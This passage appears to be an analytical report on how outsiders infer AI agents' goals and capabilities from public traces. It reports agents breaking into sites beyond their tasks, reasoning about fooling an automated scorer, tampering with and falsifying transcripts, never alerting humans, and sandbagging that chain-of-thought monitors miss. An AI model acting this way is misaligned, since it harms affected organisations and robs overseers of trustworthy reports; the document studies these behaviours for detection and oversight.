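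Australian officials learned of the access from OpenAI, so when Albanese confirmed that the company's agents were responsible, he was largely passing on what OpenAI had said. The company's and the government's confirmations are therefore not independent evidence. The assurance about the wider network, however, presumably rests on the government's own checks.

It is also unclear how relevant either statement is to the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues thought Albanese's announcement probably overlapped with the activity they had found, but the breach that OpenAI described in detail was at another agency, Services Australia. OpenAI's admission still makes the attribution more likely, because it shows that the company's agents were getting into Australian government websites in the same month.

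Other developers could help by ruling themselves out. At the October hearing, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. If the review was thorough, investigators can rule out Anthropic as a source of any unexplained activity on those sites. But outsiders can't repeat the review, and they don't have comparable statements from every other company whose models or customers might have been responsible.

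## What behaviour shows about an agent's objectives

An investigator who knows whose agent probed a website still has to work out what the agent was trying to do. That includes both the task its operator assigned and the motive for a particular step. A step can look unrelated to the task, as when an agent looking up school statistics starts testing a government site for security flaws. Public records can be good evidence of the task but are much weaker evidence of the motive. Research on inferring goals from behaviour, most of it older than these agents, explains why.

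### Working backwards from actions

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each step a number, and the system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to recover the reward function from observed actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible, and gave three algorithms for inferring one from behaviour.

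There are always many candidates. A reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour at all, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. Other candidates are less trivial. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a reward function R can be replaced by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

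without changing which policies are best. Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ can give any number to each state, except that final states get zero.

Suppose an agent has to open a database and then submit an answer, and γ is 0.9. Under R, it earns 1 point only for a correct answer. The direct route takes two steps and is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A detour through a search page adds a step, which lowers the value to 0.81. Now let Φ be 10 when the database is open and 0 otherwise. Opening the database earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, and submitting the correct answer earns 1 − 10 = −9. The direct route is worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 and the detour is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.81 × 9 = 0.81, the same values as under R. Along any route, the added terms cancel out except for the potential of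 the starting state, which is the same for every route.

An observer who inferred R′ would say the agent values access to databases and dislikes answering questions, while one who inferred R would say it simply wants to answer them. Both would predict the same behaviour, even on a different website, as long as the discount factor stayed the same, so the difference matters little. Ambiguity is more worrying between goals that produce the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere.

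*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes how much ambiguity about an agent's reward remains even with unlimited data. An agent that makes mistakes in a regular way reveals more than one that always takes the best action, because its mistakes show how much better the best action is, as well as which one it is. Under a standard model of such mistakes, with the noise set to a known level, an agent that picks one action 73% of the time and another 27% must value the first about 1 unit more, since ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. The only remaining ambiguity then comes from potentials like Φ and from shifts of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leave the average unchanged. But the observer has to know that the agent's mistakes follow the model.

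Ambiguity about an agent's objectives is mostly harmless when predicting what it will do in the same environment, but not when predicting what it will do in a new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function can fit everything the agent did in the old environment and still assign any values to actions that work differently in the new one.

For example, an agent that answers questions about official statistics and has seen the marker's answer key may be trying to report the true figure or to match the key.

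| Situation | Goal: report the true figure | Goal: match the key |
|---|---|---|
| The true figure is 500 and the key has 500 | Reports 500 | Reports 500 |
| The agency revises the figure to 520, but the key still has 500 | Reports 520 | Reports 500 |

As long as the key is right, each answer is equally likely under both goals, so a thousand answers have a combined likelihood ratio of 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1. One answer after a revision provides more evidence than all of them. If an agent with the first goal would report 520 in 95% of cases and an agent with the second goal would do so in 5%, seeing 520 multiplies the odds of the first goal by 19.

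### Goals and mistakes

Suppose the agent reports 500 after the revision. It may be trying to match the key, or it may have missed the revision while trying to report the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is very general. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but their proof applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown.

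They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner covers everything about how the agent turns its goals into actions, including false beliefs and bad habits. An explanation fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The proof is to pick the planner that produces π whatever the reward. More observation can't help identify the reward function, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

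Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual way to decide between many, is not enough to identify an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the agent has no goals and follows a fixed list of reactions. In another, its only goal is to do exactly what it does. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version, (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the opposite and reliably chooses what it least wants. Reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs to its description, so choosing the simpler one can hardly separate a goal from its opposite.

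These results rest on the mild assumption that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that an account of human biases needs a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational.

Nobody seriously thinks that the agents on DseWiki hated finding statistics and were terrible at avoiding it. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, observers reject this explanation because of assumptions they bring, not because of anything they saw the agents do. The two call these normative assumptions, such as that an agent is roughly competent and that it was usually aiming for what it achieved. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about one another's motives. The theorem rules out inferring goals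 from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not from behaviour and reasonable assumptions.

### What narrows the possibilities

An observer who can change an agent's surroundings can learn much more about its objectives than one who only watches. Nobody can identify an agent's reward function from its behaviour in one fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can choose how the environment responds to actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows.

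Passive observers can also learn more by watching an agent in different environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent's choices are random in a known way, an observer who sees it pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can recover that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a precise test of "sufficiently different". With ten states and two environments, there are 20 unknown numbers, one for each state in each environment, and the observer needs 19 independent equations from the two sets of behaviour. The remaining degree of freedom is the constant, which does not affect behaviour.

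These methods can work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites their success in steering self-driving cars through surroundings absent from the demonstrations. Human drivers are a favourable case, though, because researchers know roughly what drivers want and have a lot of video of them driving successfully.

The objectives of language-model agents are harder to infer. The goal has to stay the same across environments, but an operator can change an agent's task with a sentence, so two wiki edits by agents with different questions can't be treated as evidence about the same goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also describes the usual assumptions about rationality as unlikely to hold for these agents. The theorems assume that the agent's complete policy is known, but an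 outside observer rarely sees more than fragments of its behaviour.

Knowing an agent's task helps outsiders more than any of this evidence. They can see which actions the task doesn't explain, although they still can't identify the motive from the task alone. For example, opening the same table forty times looks strange if they don't know what question the agent was trying to answer.

### The Department of Education requests

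Cable and colleagues traced the more than 200,000 requests for the US Department of Education's civil rights data to question 250 of Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark. The question was which of South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18.

Each request to the site's data service carried codes for the year, the statistic and the state. Cable and colleagues found requests with the codes for 2017–18, victims of race-based bullying and the four states. Few other questions would need that combination. Agents had often tried year codes in order until they found the right one, as someone would if they knew the year but not the site's numbering.

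Cable and colleagues report that 99.6% of the 10,000 or more requests tagged "oai" used "a combination of the three query parameters". It is unclear whether this means the specific codes the question calls for or just the three fields, which anyone using this part of the site might fill in. One tagged request that they link to as an example has a different year, statistic and state from those in the question. An agent learning how the site worked could still have sent it, but the example suggests that 99.6% is not the share of requests with exactly the right codes. The figure also excludes the untagged requests, which made up as much as 95% of the total.

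Even so, the evidence about the task is strong. An ordinary visitor would have little reason to send thousands of requests built around these fields, and the specific codes fit a published question that developers use to test this kind of search. The agents' assigned task was therefore very probably to look something up, not to break into anything. This is the clearest case in which outsiders worked out an agent's task from public records alone, and they could do it because the question was public too. If the question had been private, they would have had the requests about bullying but no way to check their guess.

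The task only partly explains the agent's motive. An agent trying to learn the true ratio would have sent the same requests as one trying to get a good mark, like the two agents in the answer key example. The records also can't show whether the requests were part of training or testing, or why one question needed so many requests.

### Forty seconds of probing

One short episode is especially hard to interpret. The requests included a rudimentary, failed attempt to get around the site's normal filters. In the preceding 40 seconds, the site had received nine requests with odd state codes, including 0, 999 and a blank, and several that named two states at once. Cable and colleagues write that the purpose of these requests is unclear without the agents' reasoning.

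The agent may have been trying to finish its task. It needed figures for four states, so it had good reason to check whether one request could fetch several. A code such as 0 or 99 might have stood for the whole country. Even if the final attempt had worked, it might only have returned public figures for every state at once.

The agent may also have been seeking access it could use for something else. Or the operator might have told it to test the site's security, although nothing in the question about school counsellors suggests this. All three explanations predict a burst of strange requests, so the burst does little to distinguish them, and other observations would help more.

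| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task | The agent began probing after ordinary requests had failed, and stopped once it had the figures for the four states |
| Seeking access | The agent went on probing after it had the answer, or tried parts of the site with no school statistics |
| Following an order | The agent's instructions mention security testing, or agents with unrelated questions ran the same tests from the start |

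An outsider could look for some of this evidence in the web archive, which records the time of each request to the second. But if many agents were using the archive, one agent giving up and another starting could look like a single agent that kept trying. Reading the agent's instructions would quickly settle whether it was ordered to act this way, but only the operator has them.

The first two explanations can both be true. An agent might seek wider access because it expects access to help with its task. It would then probably stop when it had its answer, but it might just as well stop because the site had blocked it. To tell these apart, we would need to see the agent's reasoning or repeat the experiment with an easier route to the answer. If the agent took the easier route and left the filters alone, it had probably sought access only to get the answer.

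### What inside access revealed about the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face is the one case in which independent investigators had both the agents' instructions and their reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found over six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but according to the report, it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

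The investigators' roughly 1,300 transcripts covered most of the approximately 1,200 agents that had used the message board on OpenAI's package server. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, agents on the message board had found other ways to produce the flags.

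According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had the flags and could have had perfect scores just by submitting them. The agents' reasoning shows that they went on to attack another company because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

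Someone who knew the true scoring rules but could not read the agents' reasoning would have misjudged their objectives. An agent that has a winning answer but breaks into a company instead of submitting it seems to want something other than a good score. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this observer would have attributed the behaviour to the agents' reward function, when it came from a false belief in their planner.

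The attack also looked like an attempt to steal answers, since the agents downloaded private datasets from a platform that hosts them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. They had AI models label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour for recruitment, and each agent could have several motives.

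| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. These figures only qualify the obvious reading, since 89 of the 100 agents were also interested in solutions or records. The two motives are also hard to tell apart, because an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check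 the labels carefully, and agents that joined in one busy hour may differ from the other 600.

An observer who assumed that each agent was pursuing its own score would misread some of their behaviour. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the others, sometimes under heavy pressure from agents acting as recruiters. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this, but checking was beyond the scope of the investigation.

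Reading the agents' reasoning also changes how to interpret their attempts to hide evidence. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, though an outsider would naturally suspect that they were hiding from people. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about evading human notice. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents knew that the attack was outside their task and none of them tried to alert a human. The investigators' search found only three to six that considered doing so.

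### How far to trust the transcripts

Internal records can also be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications.

The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read them. Their reasoning is therefore better evidence than it would be if they had thought they were being watched. It is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can omit what actually led to a decision.

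A bigger problem was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

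OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last two questions are about what the agents would do in new situations, where rival accounts of their goals would imply different behaviour.

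### Asking the agent

An observer can sometimes change an agent's circumstances by asking it a question, rather than waiting for them to change. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moderation by Interrogation* with a system called Bot-Mod. They modelled their test on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and gave each agent hidden instructions to pursue one of five aims: ordinary participation, covert advertising, pushing a political or ideological agenda, spam, or elicitation, which means getting other agents to reveal secrets or do things for them.

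Bot-Mod first reads a post and gives each aim a probability. It then puts up to three questions to the agent, such as how it decided where to post. One of the three is a confident claim that the agent is really there to serve some outside goal, which the agent is invited to correct. After each answer, Bot-Mod updates the probability of each aim t:

Pₖ(t) ∝ Pₖ₋₁(t) × exp(β[ℓₖ(t) − μₖ(t)]).

Here Pₖ(t) is the probability of aim t after k answers. Bot-Mod finds ℓₖ(t) by having a language model play an agent with aim t and measuring the average log-probability per token of the real agent's answer in that role. μₖ(t) is the typical value of ℓₖ(t) for that question and aim, and β controls how much weight an answer gets. This is Bayes' rule with a cautious weighting. It compares how well each aim explains the answer, so an agent can't pass merely by sounding innocent.

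The table compares Bot-Mod with a version that only reads the post. The last row gives the F1 score for correctly naming the hidden aims of malicious agents that the system caught. The recall figures for reading alone are not in the paper but follow from its other results.

| | Familiar communities: reading only | Familiar: with questions | New communities: reading only | New: with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
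| Recall | 53% | 67% | 57% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| F1 for naming the aim | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

In familiar communities, asking questions helped catch more malicious agents but also raised more false alarms, while in new communities it mostly prevented false alarms. In both, it greatly improved identification of the agent's aim. This result bears most directly on objectives, because a post that shows something is wrong often doesn't show what. In familiar communities, questions also helped about twice as much with comments as with longer posts, presumably because a short comment leaves more to find out.

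Al-Lawati and colleagues then told the malicious agents to behave innocently if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod's recall in familiar communities rose slightly, from 67% to 71%, because agents that suddenly protested their innocence did not answer like ordinary participants. Recall fell from 64% to 53% for a language model that simply read the same kind of answers and gave a verdict. Asking for links and other details that a moderator could check made almost no difference to Bot-Mod's results, but Bot-Mod never checked them, as a human investigator could.

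The experiment was easier for Bot-Mod than real moderation would be. The agents ran on small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and each malicious agent had a hidden aim from a list that Bot-Mod already had. If an agent's aim is not on the list, Bot-Mod picks the closest one that is. Al-Lawati and colleagues also acknowledge that Bot-Mod does not account for agents that have harmless instructions but end up causing harm. The agents that probed the Department of Education seem to have been of this kind. They had an ordinary question to answer, so an interrogator may have had no secret instruction to uncover.

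An investigator also needs an agent that is still running and able to reply. DseWiki's moderator could have left a question on one of the agents' pages in June and might have had an answer within minutes. The agents had gone by the time Von Arx and colleagues read those pages in August. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with the Hugging Face attack, despite their inside access. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, so they could read what its agents had written but could not question the model.

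## What behaviour shows about an agent's capabilities

OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare data portal in the same month as the failed attempt to hack the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Anyone who judged agents' hacking ability by the failed attempt alone would have underrated it.

A success shows that a whole system could do something at least once. The system includes the model, its tools and instructions, any other agents it worked with and any person who helped. A failure doesn't prove that the system is incapable, because it might succeed with more time or a different tool. Seeing no attempt is even weaker evidence of inability. One cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that AI models get near-perfect scores on tests of hacking skill, yet security teams are not being overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Perhaps few people use the models this way, or AI-driven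 attacks look like ordinary ones, or the tests exaggerate the models' skill.

### Why an agent may show less than it can do

Bollinger and colleagues adapt the formula p(v | π, θ) from work on AI evaluation by Voudouris and colleagues. It gives the probability of a behaviour v given the context π and the system's hidden properties θ, which include its capabilities. An evaluator can hold θ fixed, change π and observe how v changes. Someone reading public records can't change the π that the operator chose, and often doesn't know what it was.

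The context can hide an agent's capabilities in several ways. The agents on DseWiki were looking up statistics, which didn't show whether they could, for example, design a drug. An agent without a tool for running code can't show how well it tests its own programs. Short time limits can also hide a capability, and some DseWiki questions had a limit of 65 seconds. Operators can also set many models to reason less before answering, which saves money but usually lowers accuracy.

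Even a company testing its own model faces these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its evaluations "a lower bound", because other prompts, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more capability. Refusals also lower the scores. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, the model scored 63%, below the expert benchmark of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score was 90%, so the model's knowledge could be above or below the benchmark.

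An agent may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is a shortfall from the model's true capability, which the tester may not know.

### Why a trace may overstate one agent

A person may have done the difficult work behind an agent's attack. An operator could write the attack and have the agent run it, and the target's records would look the same as if the agent had written it.

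Agents may also have copied their answers, as on DseWiki. Wijk and colleagues report that, before the Hugging Face attack, agents used their message board to share a cheat that worked for every task in their benchmark. A correct answer on that benchmark therefore did not show that an agent could do the task.

Many attempts in parallel can make a very unreliable agent look skilled. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

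1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that p is 0.1% and n is 1,200, roughly the number of agents that used that message board. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Much more reliable agents, making fewer attempts, would have about the same chance:

| Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 12 | 10% | 72% |
| 120 | 1% | 70% |
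| 1,200 | 0.1% | 70% |

An observer who sees only that somebody succeeded cannot tell these rows apart, however carefully they study the success. Counting the attempts helps, but the estimate remains imprecise. With exactly one success in 1,200 known attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.002% to 0.46%.

The difference between a 70% and a 0.1% chance of success matters a great deal to somebody who gives one agent one try. It may not matter to an operator who can make 1,200 tries, as long as failures take few resources and don't alert the target. At 0.1% each, 1,200 independent tries give about a 70% chance of at least one success.

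Real attempts are rarely independent. If all 1,200 agents use the same method, and it either works for all of them or for none, the chance of at least one success is still 0.1%. But if they share partial results, each can start where another stopped, and the chance may be well above 70%.

### When every recorded attempt failed

Statisticians have a simple rule for cases with no successes at all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

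p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk of death is below 1%, but should not conclude that it is zero.

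The rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to the textbook *Statistics for Business*. Public traces of agents seldom meet these conditions, so 300 failed break-ins usually don't justify the rule's estimate of a success rate below 1%.

The 300 failures might come from ten agents, each repeating one method that could not work. That would be closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% (using the exact formula, since the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for small samples). The probability of success also changes when a company updates its model or when later agents read earlier agents' notes.

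Successes may also be less likely than failures to leave a public record. If observers see every failure but only a tenth of the successes, 300 observed failures and no observed successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, rather than the 1% limit that would apply if they saw every success.

The link scanner's records contain three break-in attempts that apparently failed. Three failures in independent trials would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. These attempts were not full trials, because an agent that gives up after a few probes has not shown what it could do if it persisted.

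### Experiments on sandbagging

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two partner organisations have tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two that were did worse unless their input contained a hidden trigger, which let the red team confirm that they still had the ability. Cedar imitated the answers of a much smaller model on many kinds of task, while Oak held back only on hacking exercises. One of the three honest models sometimes switched languages while reasoning, a harmless habit that the red team had added to cause false alarms.

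The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. To classify a model correctly, they had to assign a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model no more than 50%. They classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and thought Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

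The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Cedar improved so much after training on a single correct example that they recognised it as a sandbagger. They also correctly identified one of the honest models. But they lowered their estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, and so ended with two correct answers out of five. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, and later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed it.

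| | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. The experiment does show that a strong model can imitate a weak one well enough to fool people who spend weeks of combined work on the problem. It is less clear how well this applies to models that decide for themselves to underperform, since their reasoning might reveal this.

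*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes an automated detector trained on honest and deceptive text. It caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, much as some bot detectors had learned to recognise people who tweeted about earthquakes.

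A method called cross-context consistency did better, with a recall of 67% at a false positive rate of 5%. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes the method as asking a model the same question in several ways. A model that can't do a task tends to go wrong in the same places each time, whereas one that is pretending has to choose where to fail, and its choices don't match from one version of the question to the next.

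Newer models may be better at hiding sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The first stage of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost no sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

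OpenAI's test measured whether the model could hide its underperformance when asked to, not whether it would do so unprompted. UK AISI, which ran the auditing game, searched its past testing runs for overt signs of sandbagging. It found none, which is mildly reassuring, though Cedar gave no overt signs either.

Deliberately bad work can be hard to recognise even with a full record of how it was done. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher stood in for a future AI saboteur. The researcher completed ten projects honestly, then repeated them with flaws meant to change the conclusions. Auditors had 90 minutes of working time per project, help from AI models and permission to run experiments. Over 104 audits, their AUC was 0.59, not significantly better than guessing, and they fully identified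 a flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have. Nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. The best AI auditors reached an AUC of about 0.74 without running experiments. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, a flag from a human auditor would raise the probability that a project was sabotaged to only about 1.6%.

### What auditors can do and readers of public records can't

Most of these methods depend on controlling the test. One that doesn't need access to a model's internals comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use multiple-choice questions to catch patients who exaggerate memory loss. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives a score of about 25. A score of 10 or less would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 tests, so a patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method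 on small language models told to underperform. It failed because the models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct answers.

The table compares what auditors can do with the nearest equivalent for someone reading public records.

| An auditor can | This may reveal | A reader of public records has |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question in several ways | Mistakes that don't match | Only the questions the operator set |
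| Repeat a task many times | The success rate | An unknown number of attempts |
| Set multiple-choice questions | A score below chance | Mostly open-ended tasks |
| Read the chain of thought | A stated plan to underperform | Only what the agent published |
| Train the model on a correct example | Ability that it held back | No access to the model |
| Add random noise to the model's internal numbers | Scores that rise instead of falling | No access to the model |

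The method in the bottom row comes from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024). Outside evaluators, too, often lack the access such methods require, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

Public records occasionally contain something like a repeated test. On DseWiki, for example, successive groups of agents answered the same questions. Observers could compare their answers, but matching answers may show only that the agents copied.

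An agent that doesn't expect an evaluator to read its public posts has less reason to look weak on purpose in them. Its public work might therefore be a fairer sample of its ability than a formal test, although the reader would still have to know what the agent was trying to do.

### Sophistication out of proportion to the goal

Most of the signs of autonomy that Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees suggested are also evidence about capability. One interviewee imagined a mismatch between skill and purpose, in which an AI system consistently worked at the level of a state's hackers, the top of a scale used by the research organisation RAND, while pursuing insignificant goals. Governments have few such experts and wouldn't normally assign them to trivial targets, but using an agent's skill takes few resources.

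The reasoning is sound, but a person with a capable agent can also apply great skill to a trivial goal with little effort. The mismatch between skill and goal therefore suggests that the skill was easy to come by, and is weaker evidence of who chose the goal. A hobbyist might be practising, or a criminal might be reusing a tool built for a harder target. The observer may also have misunderstood the goal, since an unimportant website can be a step towards an important one.

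Restrictions can produce the same mismatch. One agent split code across 42 web addresses to answer a single question about a jazz recording, an elaborate method it would not have needed with ordinary internet access. Whether or not the agent found the answer, the code is good evidence that it could write a program and divide it into parts.

Effort is easier to misread. The 200,000 requests for school data could have come from many agents working on the same question, each making a modest number, rather than from one extremely persistent agent.

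If an observer can't see most of the markets for passwords and tools, finding no sign that an attacker bought any is weak evidence that the attacker has a wide range of skills. The attacker might have bought them in a private channel or already had them.

Bollinger and colleagues also report a suggestion that an agent might repair the flaw it had used to break in, to keep others out. Human criminals have done this for years to keep rivals off machines they control, although Bollinger and colleagues say it has no direct analogue in human behaviour. A repair by the agent would show that it could fix the flaw as well as exploit it. However, the flaw may instead have been fixed when the site's administrator installed an update.

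One strange mistake reveals very little about how well an AI system can do other tasks. One interviewee described a system trying to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository, which no rational human attacker would do, and suggested that early rogue systems might repeat patterns from their training data in this way. The same model could be much better at other tasks, so an observer might be wrong to conclude from such a blunder that it is harmless.

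## Estimating how much outside observers miss

When AI agents misbehaved in 2026, the public learned about it weeks or months later. The table gives dates for six cases that outsiders found in public records.

| Find | Activity began | Outsiders found it | They published | Weeks from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests through a link scanner | 6 March | By 23 September | 23 September | 29 |
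| RubyGems packages | 11 May | May, but without a link to OpenAI | September | 16 to 20 |
| Further wikis and text-sharing sites | May | From 4 September | 9 September | 14 to 19 |
| DseWiki | 24 May | Late August | 4 September | 15 |
| Department of Education requests | 17 June | By 30 September | 30 September | 15 |
| Short links from the Hugging Face attack | 9 July | 11 to 21 September | 25 September | 11 |

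The activity began at various times over four months, but all six reports came out in September because few people had been looking before then. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that records from the attack stayed public for over two months before outsiders found them. Once the investigators had a lead, they needed only about two weeks. The delays therefore mostly reflect when people started searching, and later delays may be shorter.

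On the other hand, the table can only include activity that somebody found. An episode from May that was still hidden in early December would already have a delay of more than 26 weeks, so the average delay for all episodes is probably longer than for these six.

Delay matters if an early warning could have prevented something worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. This is hard to test. OpenAI apparently already knew about the wiki, and Von Arx's own team thinks that different agents carried out the attack. But public pressure might have led the company to tighten its controls. Outsiders would have had to publish within about six weeks of the first edit to DseWiki to apply that pressure in time, but they took 15 weeks.

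Some evidence would be missing no matter how early the search began. The company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining public records of agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report that agents had reached test versions of several websites, although the data there seems to have been public already. They also found that some of the agents' tactics had "left records erased or inaccessible", so public information alone could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

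### Estimating a total from two searches

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals in a population when they can't see them all. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If 10% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 10% of the fish in the lake.

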